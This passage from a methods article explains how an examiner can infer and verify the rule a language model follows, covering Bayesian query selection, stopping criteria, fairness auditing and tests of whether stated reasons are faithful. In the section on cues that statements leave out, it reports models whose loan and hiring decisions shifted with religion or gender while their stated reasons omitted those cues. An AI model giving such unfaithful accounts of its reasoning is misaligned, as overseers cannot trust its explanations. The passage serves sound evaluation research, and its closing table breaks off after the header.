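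The limit on queries no longer applies either, because its proof relies on the right rule never losing weight, and an error in the model's output can lower that weight. The examiner can still merge candidate programs into equivalence classes, because the candidates themselves give fixed outputs. But CodeARC's testing tool has no equally efficient equivalent here. The tool can run a Python function thousands of times with almost no compute, while every test of a language model is another query.

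In the closest large experiment, by Choudhury and colleagues, one language model questions another in a game of 20 Questions. Using a method called BED-LLM, the questioner must identify an animal, a celebrity or a thing from yes/no answers, without being given a list of possibilities. In each turn, the questioner does the following.

1. It asks the language model for varied hypotheses that fit the answers so far.
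2. It uses the same model to estimate how probable each earlier answer would be under each hypothesis, and discards hypotheses that make an earlier answer too improbable. Hypotheses that survive stay in the pool for the next turn.
3. It proposes several questions, estimates the expected information gain of each, and asks the best one.
4. If only one hypothesis is left, it asks directly, for example "Is it a walrus?" A wrong guess uses up a question, and the game goes on.

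The researchers tested six language models on 100 targets in each of the three categories. On average, BED-LLM raised the success rate by 37.4 percentage points over simply asking the model for its next question. These are the results for GPT-4o.

| Method | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model asks its own questions | 45% | 45% | 34% |
| Model reasons before each question | 62% | 63% | 49% |
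| Most even split of the hypotheses | 83% | 63% | 40% |
| BED-LLM | 93% | 86% | 64% |

The "most even split" method assumes that each hypothesis determines every answer. BED-LLM also allows for unclear questions, such as the earlier one about thrash metal, and therefore did better with every model and category.

Discarding hypotheses that conflict with earlier answers was just as important. When GPT-4o had the earlier answers in its prompt but no separate step removed conflicting hypotheses, it found only 25% of the animals and 19% of the things. An examiner therefore shouldn't rely on a proposal model to avoid proposing rules that the answers have already excluded.

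BED-LLM still helped when the questioner and the answerer were different models. This matters to an examiner because the proposal model may well predict different answers from those the target model gives.

In a second task, the questioner asked five multiple-choice questions about someone's taste in films, then recommended ten films. The answerer, a language model playing one of 200 users, rated the recommendations. BED-LLM scored higher than the other methods, but by less than in 20 Questions. Unlike guesses at an animal, many descriptions of someone's taste can be partly right. The same may often be true of rules for a model's behaviour.

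BED-LLM needs many calls to a language model for each question. Li and colleagues' training is one way to reduce that number. Their 8B model solved none of a set of circuit puzzles before training and 93% afterward, without any separate calculation during the game. But the skill didn't carry over to a type of puzzle not included in the training, so an examiner facing a new kind of rule would still need to do the explicit calculation.

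### When to stop

The examiner can stop when the leading class reaches a chosen probability. That threshold should depend on how serious a mistake would be and how much work another query takes. In the noisy run above, "powers of two" reached 0.959 after two queries. A third "no", for the input 40, would have raised it to 0.995.

Checking the weights after every answer doesn't bias them, because a posterior means the same thing whether or not the examiner planned to stop there. An ordinary significance test, by contrast, becomes unreliable if the researcher keeps collecting data until the result looks good. But if the prior or the noise rate is wrong, a threshold of 0.95 may give far less than 95% accuracy, as the CodeARC results show.

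A fixed budget is useful for making sure the run ends, but the leading rule may still be wrong when the budget runs out. The examiner can also stop if no available query would change the weights. At that point, the classes that still carry weight all predict the same answers on every available input.

Before accepting the winning rule, the examiner should check its error rate on the separate random sample described earlier. This check doesn't depend on the prior, so it can reveal a mistake that the prior caused.

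An examiner who uses random tests must also decide when the estimate of the error rate is precise enough to stop. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes optstop, a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that stops testing when the range of plausible values for a score is narrow enough. In the paper's experiments, the 97% interval had to be less than 5 percentage points wide. Pilditch ran nine sets of up to 2,000 trials in full, then worked out where the tool would have stopped. It would have skipped between 57% and 97% of the trials and changed the score by 0.6 percentage points on average and 2.2 at most.

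Scores near 0 or 1 needed fewer trials than those in the middle. By the usual normal approximation, estimating an error rate near 10% to that precision takes about 680 independent tests, and one near 50% takes about 1,900. The tool requires test items in random order, so they shouldn't include queries chosen to separate the candidates.

A low estimated rate can also be misleading early on, because a rare event may not have happened yet. When the estimate is below 1%, Pilditch's tool multiplies the width of the interval by five before checking whether to stop. An examiner needs similar caution with rare exceptions, because a model that rejects every applicant from one small town may look consistent for hundreds of random applications.

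Repeating a single input is a smaller version of the same problem. *Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers* (2026) proposes repeating a question until the probability that some answer is the model's most likely one exceeds 1 − δ. For yes-or-no answers and a δ of 0.05, four identical answers are enough if every possible rate of yes is equally probable beforehand. Two are enough if the examiner already knows the model gives its usual answer 90% of the time.

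### Reporting what survives

When a run ends, rules other than the winner usually still have some weight. The examiner should report them too, with their weights and an input on which each differs from the winner. A simple method is to list the most probable classes until their total weight reaches 95%. In the noisy run, this list would contain "powers of two", "multiples of 8" and "even numbers" after the no at 12, but only "powers of two" after the no at 24. The report should also give the prior, the assumed noise rate, the number of queries and the error rate on the random tests.

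Sometimes the examiner can stop before finding the rule. Suppose the only question is what share of the numbers from 1 to 100 get a yes. At the start, the share ranges from 7% to 50% under the four rules in the running example. If the rules are exact, a no at 12 leaves only "powers of two" and "multiples of 8", so the share must be 7% or 12%. The examiner could then report 9.5%, give or take 2.5 points, and stop.

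*Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to test whether a language model treats two groups of people equally well. Its method, BAFA (Bounded Active Fairness Auditor), applies to models that give scores, such as how toxic a comment is. For each group, BAFA measures how often a randomly chosen toxic comment gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. The difference between the two groups is the *fairness gap*.

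BAFA's candidates are small language models, called *surrogates*, rather than rules written in words or code. Each surrogate reproduces the target's scores on the queried inputs to within a set tolerance. In each round, BAFA trains one surrogate to make the gap as large as possible and another to make it as small as possible. The true gap should lie between the two surrogates' gaps. BAFA then queries the inputs on which the two surrogates disagree most. It stops when half the distance between their gaps is below a chosen limit, and reports the midpoint.

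The researchers tried this on a toxicity classifier they had deliberately biased and on GPT-4.1-mini, which guessed people's occupations from short biographies. The table shows how many queries it took for the average error over 20 runs to fall below a given level. Stratified sampling, the comparison method, draws random inputs from each group.

| Target | Error in the fairness gap | BAFA | Stratified sampling |
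|---|---|---|---|
| Biased toxicity classifier | 0.02 | 144 | 5,956 |
| Biased toxicity classifier | 0.05 | 80 | 452 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.02 | 340 | 1,748 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.05 | 148 | 212 |

The largest saving, a factor of 41, is uncertain because the 95% interval for stratified sampling runs from 1,268 to 7,652 queries. The saving is also much smaller for GPT-4.1-mini, and BAFA did worse than random sampling on that model for roughly the first 100 to 120 queries. More importantly, the researchers could count these queries only because they knew the true gap. A real auditor would have to rely on the width of BAFA's interval to decide when to stop.

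That width is a good guide when the surrogates resemble the target. The interval contained the true gap more than 95% of the time for the toxicity classifier, but less often for GPT-4.1-mini, which is much larger than the surrogates and built differently. Hartmann and colleagues therefore advise treating the interval in such cases as a working estimate, not a guarantee. The interval covers only the surrogates that BAFA can build, and the target may behave in ways that none of them can reproduce.

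## When the true rule is missing or the tests only confirm

A list of written rules has the same limit as BAFA's surrogates, because the procedure picks a winner even if the true rule isn't on the list. Even when the true rule is on the list, an examiner can settle on a wrong one by testing only inputs that the wrong rule accepts. The answers then agree with the wrong rule, but they may also agree with the true one.

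### A list without the true rule

Suppose the target model in the running example follows "numbers greater than 7", which fits 8, 16 and 64 but isn't one of the four candidates. The examiner queries 12 and gets a yes. With exact rules, this leaves "even numbers" at 0.6 and "multiples of 4" at 0.4. The examiner then queries 10 to separate them, and another yes puts "even numbers" at 1.00. The run ends because no further query has any expected gain. Yet "even numbers" is wrong on 49 of the 100 numbers: the 46 odd numbers above 7, and 2, 4 and 6.

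The arithmetic is correct, but the weights sum to 1 over whatever rules are on the list, even if all of them are wrong. The weights therefore show only how the candidates compare with one another.

Allowing for noise doesn't solve the problem. At a noise rate of 10%, the same two answers give "even numbers" a weight of 0.91. If the examiner then queries 9, the model answers yes, which contradicts all four rules. Each rule gives that answer a probability of 0.1, so the factor cancels out and the weights don't change.

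The total that Bayes' rule divides by does show how surprising an answer was. It is the probability that the whole list of rules gave to the answer in advance, which was only 0.1 at 9. One such answer means little, because noise alone would produce it one time in ten. Three in a row, at 9, 15 and 21, would have a probability of 0.001. The total is worth recording with every answer.

Choosing queries by information gain makes such surprises less likely, because inputs like 9, on which all the candidates agree, score zero. (An overconfident prior, like those in the CodeARC runs, can end a run just as wrongly when the right rule is on the list but has too little weight.)

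### Tests that a wrong rule will pass

In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule. To find the rule, they wrote down other sets of three numbers, with a reason for each, and Wason told them whether each set fitted. The rule was "three numbers in increasing order". Many students guessed something narrower, such as "increasing by two", and tried sets like 8, 10, 12, which always got a yes.

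Only six students got the rule right at their first announcement. Twenty-two announced a wrong rule first, and one never announced any. For each set that fitted their reasons, the six successful students tried an average of 1.79 sets that didn't. The average for the 22 was 0.24, and 15 of them had tried only sets that fitted. The six also tried more sets before announcing a rule, eight on average compared with fewer than four for the others. After Wason told students that their rule was wrong, their next set still fitted it more than half the time.

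Testing a set that doesn't fit the guess can refute it only if the answer is yes. The set 6, 4, 2 gets a no, which "increasing by two" also predicts, so the test doesn't rule out that guess.

Psychologists often called this habit confirmation bias. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, preferred *positive testing*, which means testing cases the guess predicts will get a yes. A *negative test* uses a case the guess predicts will get a no. Either kind can refute a wrong guess, depending on how the guess overlaps with the true rule. The table shows this for someone whose guess is "multiples of 4".

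| True rule | The guess is | Can a positive test refute it? | Can a negative test refute it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even numbers | too narrow | no | yes (10 gets a yes) |
| Multiples of 8 | too broad | yes (12 gets a no) | no |
| Powers of two | partly overlapping | yes (12 gets a no) | yes (2 gets a yes) |
| Odd numbers | entirely separate | yes (any multiple of 4 gets a no) | yes (9 gets a yes) |
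| Multiples of 4 | correct | no | no |

Wason designed his task so that the obvious guesses would be too narrow. An examiner usually doesn't know which row applies, but may know roughly how often the target model answers yes. Let t be the share of inputs that the true rule accepts and h the share that the guess accepts. Let a be the chance that a positive test refutes the guess, and b the chance that a negative test does. The inputs that the true rule accepts lie either inside or outside the guess, so

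t = h(1 − a) + (1 − h)b.

If the guess is about the right size (h = t), this simplifies to a = b(1 − t)/t. Positive tests are then more likely than negative tests to refute the guess when the true rule accepts fewer than half of the inputs.

For example, suppose a target model rejects 10 of 100 loan applicants. The examiner's rule also predicts 10 rejections, but only five are correct. Testing one of the 10 predicted rejections exposes an error in the rule half the time. Testing one of the other 90 applicants exposes an error only 5.6% of the time, because the model rejects just five of them.

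If the examiner has a log of past decisions, a better way to find those five is to check the ten rejected applicants in it. Half of them won't fit the rule, and finding them takes no queries. Klayman and Ha recommend this for rare outcomes too, and count it as another form of positive testing.

The assumption about size is important. In Wason's task, "increasing by two" accepts far fewer sets of numbers than the true rule, and all of them satisfy the true rule, so positive tests could never refute that guess. This holds even though, as Klayman and Ha note, the true rule accepts only about one in six sets, which might seem to favour positive tests.

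### When a language model supplies the candidates

In *Wild Guesses and Mild Guesses in Active Concept Learning*, Chari and Pattanaik (2026) argue that positive testing has a further advantage when a language model writes the candidate rules. They tested this with 12 hidden rules about the numbers from 0 to 100. Gemini 2.5 Flash proposed Python programs that fitted the answers so far, and wrote more when few programs still had much weight. The learner chose its queries by expected information gain, by positive testing of the leading program, or at random. The table shows how many queries the learner took to settle on a rule, with a limit of 50.

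| Hidden rule | Random | Positive tests | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Easy* | | | |
| Square numbers | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Multiples of 4 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Odd numbers | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| Powers of 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| *Medium* | | | |
| Even numbers below 30 | 17 | 31 | 17 |
| Multiples of 3 or 7 | 13 | not found | 8 |
| Odd multiples of 3 | 21 | 35 | 14 |
| Numbers ending in 6 | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| *Hard* | | | |
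| Digits sum to less than 8 | not found | not found | 43 |
| Remainder of 5 when divided by 9 | 41 | not found | 31 |
| One less than a prime | not found | not found | not found |
| Twice a square, minus 2 | not found | not found | not found |

Information gain was best or tied for best on every medium rule, but slowest on every easy one. Chari and Pattanaik's explanation is that a very informative answer eliminates most of the programs, so Gemini must write new ones to fit an awkward set of answers. Many of the new programs are invalid or too specific. They argue that positive tests keep the answers within a range where Gemini writes good programs, so confirmation bias may be a sensible adaptation to a limited supply of ideas.

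The results don't support that argument well. Random queries did at least as well as positive tests on all 12 rules, including the four easy ones. Random queries aren't restricted to a safe range, so safety can't be the whole reason positive tests beat information gain on the easy rules. The study is also small, with a single count for each rule and method and no measure of how much the counts would vary across repeated runs.

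The weights can also be wrong. In one run guided by information gain, the hidden rule was "multiples of 4", and the right program led with a weight of 0.83 before the first query. After a yes to 64, "powers of 2" led with 0.94. After a yes to 32, it reached 1.00 and stayed there until a yes to 36 refuted it three queries later. Both rules accept 64 and 32, so neither answer should have favoured either rule. But Chari and Pattanaik applied the size principle, which favours narrower rules after each yes, to inputs that the learner had chosen. From 0 to 100 there are 26 multiples of 4 and seven powers of 2, so their formula favours "powers of 2" by (26/7)², or about 14, after the two answers. This mistake may have slowed the run as much as the choice of queries did.

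In the matching run with positive tests, "powers of 2" was the leading guess at first. The learner happened to test 1, got a no, and switched to the right rule. This is the partly overlapping case in Klayman and Ha's scheme, where a positive test can refute the guess. If the learner had drawn 4 or 16, it would have got a yes.

No method found the last two hard rules. As Chari and Pattanaik point out, choosing good queries can't make up for a proposal model that almost never generates the right rule. LLM-PV had similar trouble with "the input plus 47 is prime". Chari and Pattanaik suggest starting with positive tests and switching to information gain when progress stalls, but they didn't test this.

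### How language models test their own guesses

An examiner might want a language model to choose the queries as well. Two studies adapted Wason's task to test how well models do this.

Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, gave models three numbers that fitted four different rules, including the hidden one. For example, the numbers 79, 43, 31 are all prime, all positive, never increase, and include a prime. For 45 turns, the model alternated between guessing the rule and testing a new set of numbers, and it succeeded if it stated the right rule at any point. Each model played 80 games. The total of 11 models counts each of three Qwen3 models twice, once with a reasoning mode and once without.

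With ordinary instructions, success ranged from 6% for the smallest Qwen3 without reasoning to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. All 11 models made fewer negative tests than positive ones, with negative shares from 12% to 42% (converted from the paper's ratios).

Models that ran negative tests more often also tended to succeed more often, but reasoning ability mattered separately. When the largest Qwen3 used its reasoning mode, its success rate rose from 33% to 41%, although its share of negative tests fell from 33% to 12%.

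Jhaveri and colleagues then tried two prompts based on remedies developed for people. *Think-in-Opposites* tells the model to pick a feature of an example and test a set of numbers with the opposite feature. *Dual-Goal* asks for two rules, one for sets labelled DAX and one for all other sets, labelled MED. Klayman and Ha describe an earlier study in which this relabelling helped participants greatly, although the participants made even fewer negative tests. They made positive tests of both rules, and a positive test of the MED rule is also a negative test of the DAX rule.

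These are the average success rates.

| Models | Ordinary prompt | Think-in-Opposites | Dual-Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with reasoning | 42% | 55% | 57% |
| Five without reasoning | 19% | 25% | 13% |

The paper's headline improvement, from 42% to 56%, matches the average for the models with reasoning. The other models did worse with Dual-Goal. Most of the reasoning models also wrote more text per turn with either prompt, so the improvement took more computation.

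Training can replace the Think-in-Opposites prompt. After training on games it had played with that prompt, the largest Qwen3 solved 64% of the games with the ordinary prompt, up from 41%. On a different task, working out which objects switch on a machine, training raised its score from 57% to 77%, but the untrained model scored 86% with the Think-in-Opposites prompt.

In one of their smaller experiments, they separated the two failures by giving three Qwen3 models a list of 12 possible rules, always including the true one, and allowing four tests. With the ordinary prompt, the models now succeeded between 69% and 79% of the time. Think-in-Opposites roughly doubled the ratio of negative to positive tests for the two larger models, but raised success by two percentage points for one and not at all for the other. The smallest model gained nine points. The task was shorter than in the main experiment,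 so the results aren't directly comparable, but much of the difficulty seems to have been thinking of the right rule.

The second study, *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026), used words instead of numbers. A model saw three items, such as a pocketed bat, a skimmer (a bird) and a tarsier, and had to find the category they shared. The answer was "animals", but all three items were vertebrates, a narrower category. The researchers built all 100 games this way so that the first guess would usually be too narrow and only a negative test could refute it. Each of the 12 models had 20 turns per game to test new items or guess.

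GPT-5.2-Chat solved 75% of the games, and 73% of its tests were negative. The models without reasoning solved at most 41%, and between 18% and 34% of their tests were negative. GPT-5-Nano solved only 12% despite using reasoning. Across the 12 models, those with a higher share of positive tests tended to have lower success rates (a rank correlation of −0.78). Within most models, success was also lower when the share of positive tests was higher. In the games that GPT-5.2-Chat won, about 20% of its tests were positive, compared with 50% in the games it lost.

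Bertolazzi and colleagues call negative testing the main driver of success. Their evidence is a correlation, which is too weak to support that conclusion, and it comes from games built to reward negative tests. Refuting a guessed rule that is too broad would take positive tests. They didn't try any remedy, so they couldn't check whether making a model test differently would help it win.

They also found that in lost games, the models' guesses drifted away from the right category. In 92% of the games GPT-5.2-Chat lost, it considered at least one rule about the words themselves, such as their first letter or number of syllables. A model may well resort to such rules after running out of better ideas, and more negative tests wouldn't supply the missing category.

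### Remedies and their costs

#### Reserving probability for "none of these"

The examiner can add "none of these" to the list of candidate rules. This entry makes no definite prediction, so the simplest choice is to treat yes and no as equally likely under it. Suppose it starts with a weight of 0.10 in the running example, the four candidates share the other 0.90, and the noise rate is 10%. If the model really follows "numbers greater than 7", the yeses to 12 and 10 leave "none of these" at 0.09. But each yes to an odd number multiplies its odds by 5, because a yes has probability 0.5 under "none of these" and 0.1 under each of the four rules. Its weight rises to 0.34 after 9, 0.72 after 15 and 0.93 after 21.

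The new entry also gives the examiner a reason to query 9. The expected gain from that query, calculated before the examiner sees the yes, rises from zero to only 0.06 bits.

The reserve means more queries when the list was complete. In the earlier run that ended with "powers of two" at 0.959 after two queries, the reserve would hold it to 0.886, and reaching 0.95 would take a third query. The size of the reserve is also a guess. "None of these" also gains weight if the model is noisier than the examiner assumed, so a high value means that something is wrong but doesn't identify the cause.

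#### Asking for new candidates after a surprise

When an answer contradicts every leading rule, the examiner should first repeat the query to rule out a one-off error, then try a similar input. If the contradiction persists, the examiner should ask the proposal model for more rules. Some of these requests should omit the current list of rules, because it might steer the model towards small variations on rules that have already failed.

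This takes more computing and may produce poor rules, as Chari and Pattanaik found with Gemini. A rule like "even numbers, and also 9" fits the surprising answer but makes no other new predictions. Any rule written after an answer will fit it, so the fit is weak evidence. The examiner should test new rules on inputs that the proposal model hasn't seen.

#### Mixing in random inputs

Random inputs would soon have exposed the wrong guess in Wason's task, "increasing by two". About one random set in six is in increasing order, but almost none increase by two, so ten random sets would have had an 84% chance of refuting the guess. In the running example, five random numbers would have a 97% chance of including one on which "even numbers" is wrong.

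Random queries are slow to separate the listed candidates, so a reasonable compromise is to make every fourth or fifth query random during the run and keep a fresh random sample for the final check.

If the leading rule matches the target model on all of 59 random inputs, the examiner can conclude with 95% confidence that the two disagree on less than 5% of inputs. If they disagreed on 5%, the chance of 59 matches would be 0.95^59, or 4.8%, and it would be lower still at a higher disagreement rate. A sample with one disagreement needs 93 inputs to support the same conclusion. If the examiner changes the rule to account for a disagreement, the new rule must be tested on a new sample.

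This check assumes that the target model almost always follows its rule. If the model departs from its rule 10% of the time, even the correct rule has only a 0.2% chance of matching all 59 answers. The examiner should then compare the disagreement rate with the noise rate instead of expecting perfect agreement.

A rule can also have an overall error rate below 5% and still be useless. If a target model rejects 3% of applicants, the rule "approve everyone" is wrong 3% of the time and has a 17% chance of passing the check. The examiner can catch this by drawing separate samples from past approvals and past rejections, which requires a second set of 59.

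The result applies only to the kind of input sampled. If the 59 applications came from last year's salaried applicants, they provide no such limit for self-employed applicants or for applications written to get around the rule.

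## Testing whether a stated reason is the rule in use

Once the target model has stated a rule, the examiner may only need to check whether the model uses that rule, rather than find out which of many rules it uses. This can take fewer queries, but the examiner has to do some of the work before the first one.

1. The examiner records the statement word for word before making any test query.
2. A reader who hasn't seen the new answers, or a second language model, works out which answer the statement implies for each of a range of new inputs.
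3. The examiner lists rival rules that fit the answers collected so far, including rules based on cues that the statement doesn't mention.
4. The examiner picks inputs on which the stated rule and its rivals predict different answers.
5. After querying the target model, the examiner compares its answers with the predictions and reports the odds for and against the stated rule.

An examiner who works out the predictions afterwards can easily be too generous. Faced with a yes to 24, someone might decide that "powers of two" was just a loose way of saying "numbers built from twos". (Mayne and colleagues' criterion for faithfulness relies on predictions of this kind too.)

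### Choosing queries to test one rule

In the running example, 12 is the best query for identifying the rule, because it splits the weight evenly. To test only "powers of two", the examiner puts the other three rules into one group with a total weight of 0.6. The uncertainty about whether the stated rule is right is then

−0.4 log₂ 0.4 − 0.6 log₂ 0.6 = 0.529 + 0.442 = 0.971 bits.

For the input 24, "powers of two" predicts no and all three rivals predict yes. If the rules are exact, either answer settles whether "powers of two" is the rule in use, so the query provides the full 0.971 bits.

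For the input 12, a yes has probability 0.5 and would also settle the question, by eliminating "powers of two". A no would leave "powers of two" at 0.8 and "multiples of 8" at 0.2, with an entropy of 0.722 bits. The average entropy after the query is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.722 = 0.361 bits, so the gain is 0.971 − 0.361 = 0.610 bits.

| Query | Gain in bits about which rule is right | Gain about "powers of two" alone | The same, 10% noise |
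|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.971 | 0.971 | 0.512 |
| 12 | 1 | 0.610 | 0.342 |
| 10 | 0.881 | 0.281 | 0.137 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.281 | 0.137 |
| 4 | 0.469 | 0.079 | 0.022 |

At a noise rate of 10%, one answer is no longer enough to identify the rule. The stated rule, "powers of two", starts with a probability of 0.4, or odds of 2 to 3. A "no" at 24 has a probability of 0.9 under that rule and 0.1 under each rival, so it multiplies the odds by 9, to 6 to 1. The numbers 40 and 56 separate the rules in the same way.

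| After a no to | Odds on "powers of two" | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 6 to 1 | 0.857 |
| 24 and 40 | 54 to 1 | 0.982 |
| 24, 40 and 56 | 486 to 1 | 0.998 |

Three noes at 12, 20 and 28 would have left the probability at 0.80, because "multiples of 8" predicts all three of them too.

Another advantage of inputs like 24 is that the factor of 9 doesn't depend on how the examiner divided the weight among the rivals, since they all predict the same answer. At 12 the factor does depend on that division, and with the weights used here a no multiplies the odds by only 3.9. An examiner who has used 24, 40 and 56 can therefore report the combined factor of 729 separately from the prior. A reader who gave the stated rule only a 5% chance could apply the same factor and arrive at 97%.

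The figure of 0.998 is still conditional on one of the four rules being correct. If the examiner had reserved 0.10 for "none of these", the three "no" answers would have brought "powers of two" to 0.953. Some of the missing rules are narrower than the stated one. A model that accepted only 8, 16 and 64 would also answer no to 24, 40 and 56, and so would one that followed "powers of two above 4". The stated rule predicts yes for both 2 and 32, so querying them would expose these narrower rules, although 32 looked useless when the list held only the four original rules.

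A search of preprints posted since June 2025 found no study that uses Bayesian methods to select queries for testing whether a chain of thought is faithful. Chan and Cotterell's targets are Python functions, which don't give reasons, and the studies below that test stated reasons choose their inputs in other ways. It is unknown how many queries, if any, Bayesian selection would save when testing real explanations.

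### Vague statements and reasons for a single case

Suppose the target model had said that its numbers "are all built from twos". Readers might split evenly on whether this includes 24, so the vague statement would give yes and no a probability of 0.5 each. With 10% noise, a no would multiply the statement's odds against a rule that includes 24 by 5, but a yes would divide them by only 1.8. Three yeses would divide the odds on "powers of two" by 729 and the odds on the vague statement by about 6.

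The examiner can check how vague a statement is by having two people apply it separately to the same twenty inputs and seeing where they disagree. The examiner can then ask the target model to clarify the statement, as long as this happens before the test queries, and add the reply to the statement. If some inputs remain unclear, it is better to test only the clear ones and report what share of the inputs they make up.

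Translating the stated rule into code removes this uncertainty, but someone has to check the translation. In *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025) gave GPT-4 sets of coloured shapes labelled according to a hidden rule, such as "blue or small". For each new set, GPT-4 had to state the rule and label the shapes. GPT-3.5 drafted a Python version of each stated rule, and the researchers reviewed and corrected the code for all the simpler rules and a sample of the harder ones.

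A model may also give a reason that covers only one case, such as "approved because she has held the same job for nine years". This implies nothing definite about other applicants, but the examiner can test it as a claim about her application by shortening the job history and changing nothing else. If the model now rejects her, the job history mattered. If it still approves her, the job history wasn't necessary. It may still have counted, since her other strengths could have been enough without it. Repeating the edit on a weaker version of the application would help show whether it counted.

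To test the reason on other applicants, the examiner has to turn it into a rule, for example "approve anyone with at least five years in the same job". If that rule fails, the error may be in the examiner's generalisation and not in the stated reason.

Some stated rules look general but cover only single cases. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, gave three models the 480 grid puzzles of ConceptARC, a simpler relative of ARC-AGI-1, and asked for a written rule with each answer. Some of the rules listed a separate case for each worked example, so they make no prediction for a grid that resembles none of the examples.

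### Finding cues that the statement leaves out

The stated rule may predict most answers while another cue changes a few of them. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the search for such cues in hiring, loan and university admission decisions.

1. A language model reads 30 of the applications, without the target model's decisions, and suggests attributes that might affect them.
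2. For each attribute, a language model edits applications to produce pairs, one with the attribute made prominent and one with it removed or reversed.
3. The target model decides both versions. Another model checks whether the target cited the attribute as a reason in the pairs where the decision flipped.
4. The method drops any attribute that the target cited in more than 30% of those pairs.
5. For the others, it tests whether more decisions flipped one way than the other. Random slips should flip about as many decisions in each direction, so they tend to cancel out.

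The method begins with a few hundred applications and doubles the number at each stage. It stops testing an attribute when the evidence is strong or a significant result is very unlikely. Stopping early saved about a third of the calls. The method also makes the significance threshold stricter in proportion to the number of attributes tested, because otherwise some would pass by chance.

Across 2,500 pairs of loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4's approval rate was 3.7 percentage points higher when a sentence in the application gave the applicant a minority religion. The model cited religion in only 12.4% of the pairs where its decision flipped. In one of these pairs, it called the applicant's debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable problem in one version and said the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio in the other. In hiring, five of the seven models favoured women in at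 least one version of the test but did not usually cite gender as a reason.

Effects of this size wouldn't show up in three or four well-chosen queries. A rule based only on the applicant's finances could correctly predict nearly all of these loan decisions, so it would pass most tests against rival rules that ignore finances. Whether it counts as a faithful statement depends on how complete the examiner needs it to be. Barez and colleagues require a faithful statement to include all the causally important factors, but they don't say how large an effect must be to count as important.

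The results need some caution because a third of the detected biases have a 95% confidence interval that includes zero. They also depend on the choice of a 30% cutoff, which excludes a cue that the model cites in 40% of the flipped decisions, even though it omits the cue in the other 60%.

### When every input brings new reasoning

Many models write a new chain of thought for every input, so each answer comes with its own stated reason. Suppose the target model first states the rule "powers of two" but, when given 24, writes that 24 is a multiple of 8 and answers yes. The answer fits the new reasoning but contradicts the recorded rule. An examiner who compared each answer only with the reasoning beside it would count a success every time, even if the rule changed from one number to the next. It therefore helps to score separately how many answers fit the recorded rule and how many fit their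 own chain of thought.

Loo and colleagues measured only whether GPT-4's labels agreed with the rule it stated in the same reply. GPT-4 restated its rule for each set of shapes, and 96.3% of its labels on the simpler rules fitted the statement. This doesn't show whether the rule stated for one set would have predicted the labels for the next. The task gave GPT-4 good reason to change its rule between sets, because it received the correct labels for each set before moving on.

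A model can also state different rules for the same evidence. Beger and colleagues ran each of their models three times on 48 test grids and classified the stated rules as intended, unintended or incorrect. A model's rule fell into the same category in all three runs for only 54% to 56% of the grids. The rules may have varied even more, since two different rules can both be unintended. So before testing, the examiner should ask for the rule several times, in separate conversations, and add each distinct version to the list. If no version comes up in most of the conversations, the model doesn't have a single stated rule to test.

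The test queries should go in new conversations. If the model's stated reason is still in the context, the model may follow it only because it is there.

Asking for a reason can change the answers. When Loo and colleagues asked GPT-4 to state the rule as well as label the shapes, its accuracy in the last quarter of the sets for the simpler rules fell from 98.7% to 93.4%. For the harder rules, accuracy fell from 73.7% to 68.7%. The examiner should collect some answers without asking for a reason, particularly if users won't ask for one.

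### Telling a slip from another rule

When an answer contradicts the stated rule, the model may have followed another rule, or it may have followed the stated one and made a mistake. For eight numbers up to 100 (24, 40, 48, 56, 72, 80, 88 and 96), "powers of two" predicts no and all three rival rules predict yes. Suppose the target model answers yes to 48, 80 and 96 and no to the other five. If it followed "powers of two" and made mistakes 10% of the time, the chance of three or more yeses would be only 3.8%.

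Which answers missed is more informative than how many. These three numbers are the only multiples of 16 among the eight, and three random slips would fall on exactly those three one time in 56. The model's yes to 8 had ruled out "multiples of 16". If that yes was a slip, the rule fails to match one of the eleven answers, while "powers of two" fails to match three. The answers favour "multiples of 16" by a factor of 81.

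The examiner can also check whether the model can apply its stated rule by asking directly whether 48 is a power of two. If it wrongly says yes, its earlier yes to 48 may have been an arithmetic error. If it correctly says no, such an error becomes less likely. The model's reasoning about 48 may also give a hint, but that reasoning is part of what the examiner is testing.

Claude Sonnet 4 often stated the intended rule for Beger and colleagues' puzzles even when it got the grid wrong. This happened in 29.6% of its wrong answers when it read the puzzles as text. Some of those grids were correct but in the wrong format. Claude solved 55.0% of the puzzles under the researchers' strict scoring and 59.2% when they accepted other formats.

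Any stated rule looks faithful if the examiner excuses enough mismatches between the rule and the output. When OpenAI's o3 worked from images, it stated the intended rule but produced the wrong grid about 94 times. Yet the researchers judged that its stated rule matched its grid in 97.4% of the cases they could assess. They seem to have excused many of the mismatches as errors of vision, such as misjudging the size of the grid, and they may well be right. But the examiner should decide before the test which kinds of mismatch to count as slips.

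### Tests with known rules

A stated reason is easier to judge if the examiner already knows the rule. Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024), in *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, built ArticulateRules, a set of tests for this purpose. They did most of the work by June 2023, so the results are now mainly of historical interest, but the design is still useful.

Each task has a simple rule about a string of five words, such as "contains the word 'lizard'". The model sees labelled examples and labels a new string. The researchers first checked that it could do this on ordinary strings, then on strings altered in up to 15 ways, for example by misspelling a word, translating it or changing its case. The altered strings help identify the exact rule, since only an input like "DOG" can show whether "contains the word 'dog'" depends on case. After these checks, they asked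 the model to choose between two statements of the rule, or to state it in its own words. They accepted an unexpected statement if it described the model's behaviour on a wide range of strings.

The table gives each model's average accuracy on the three rules it had applied best.

| Model | Ordinary strings | Altered strings | Choice of two statements | Free statement |
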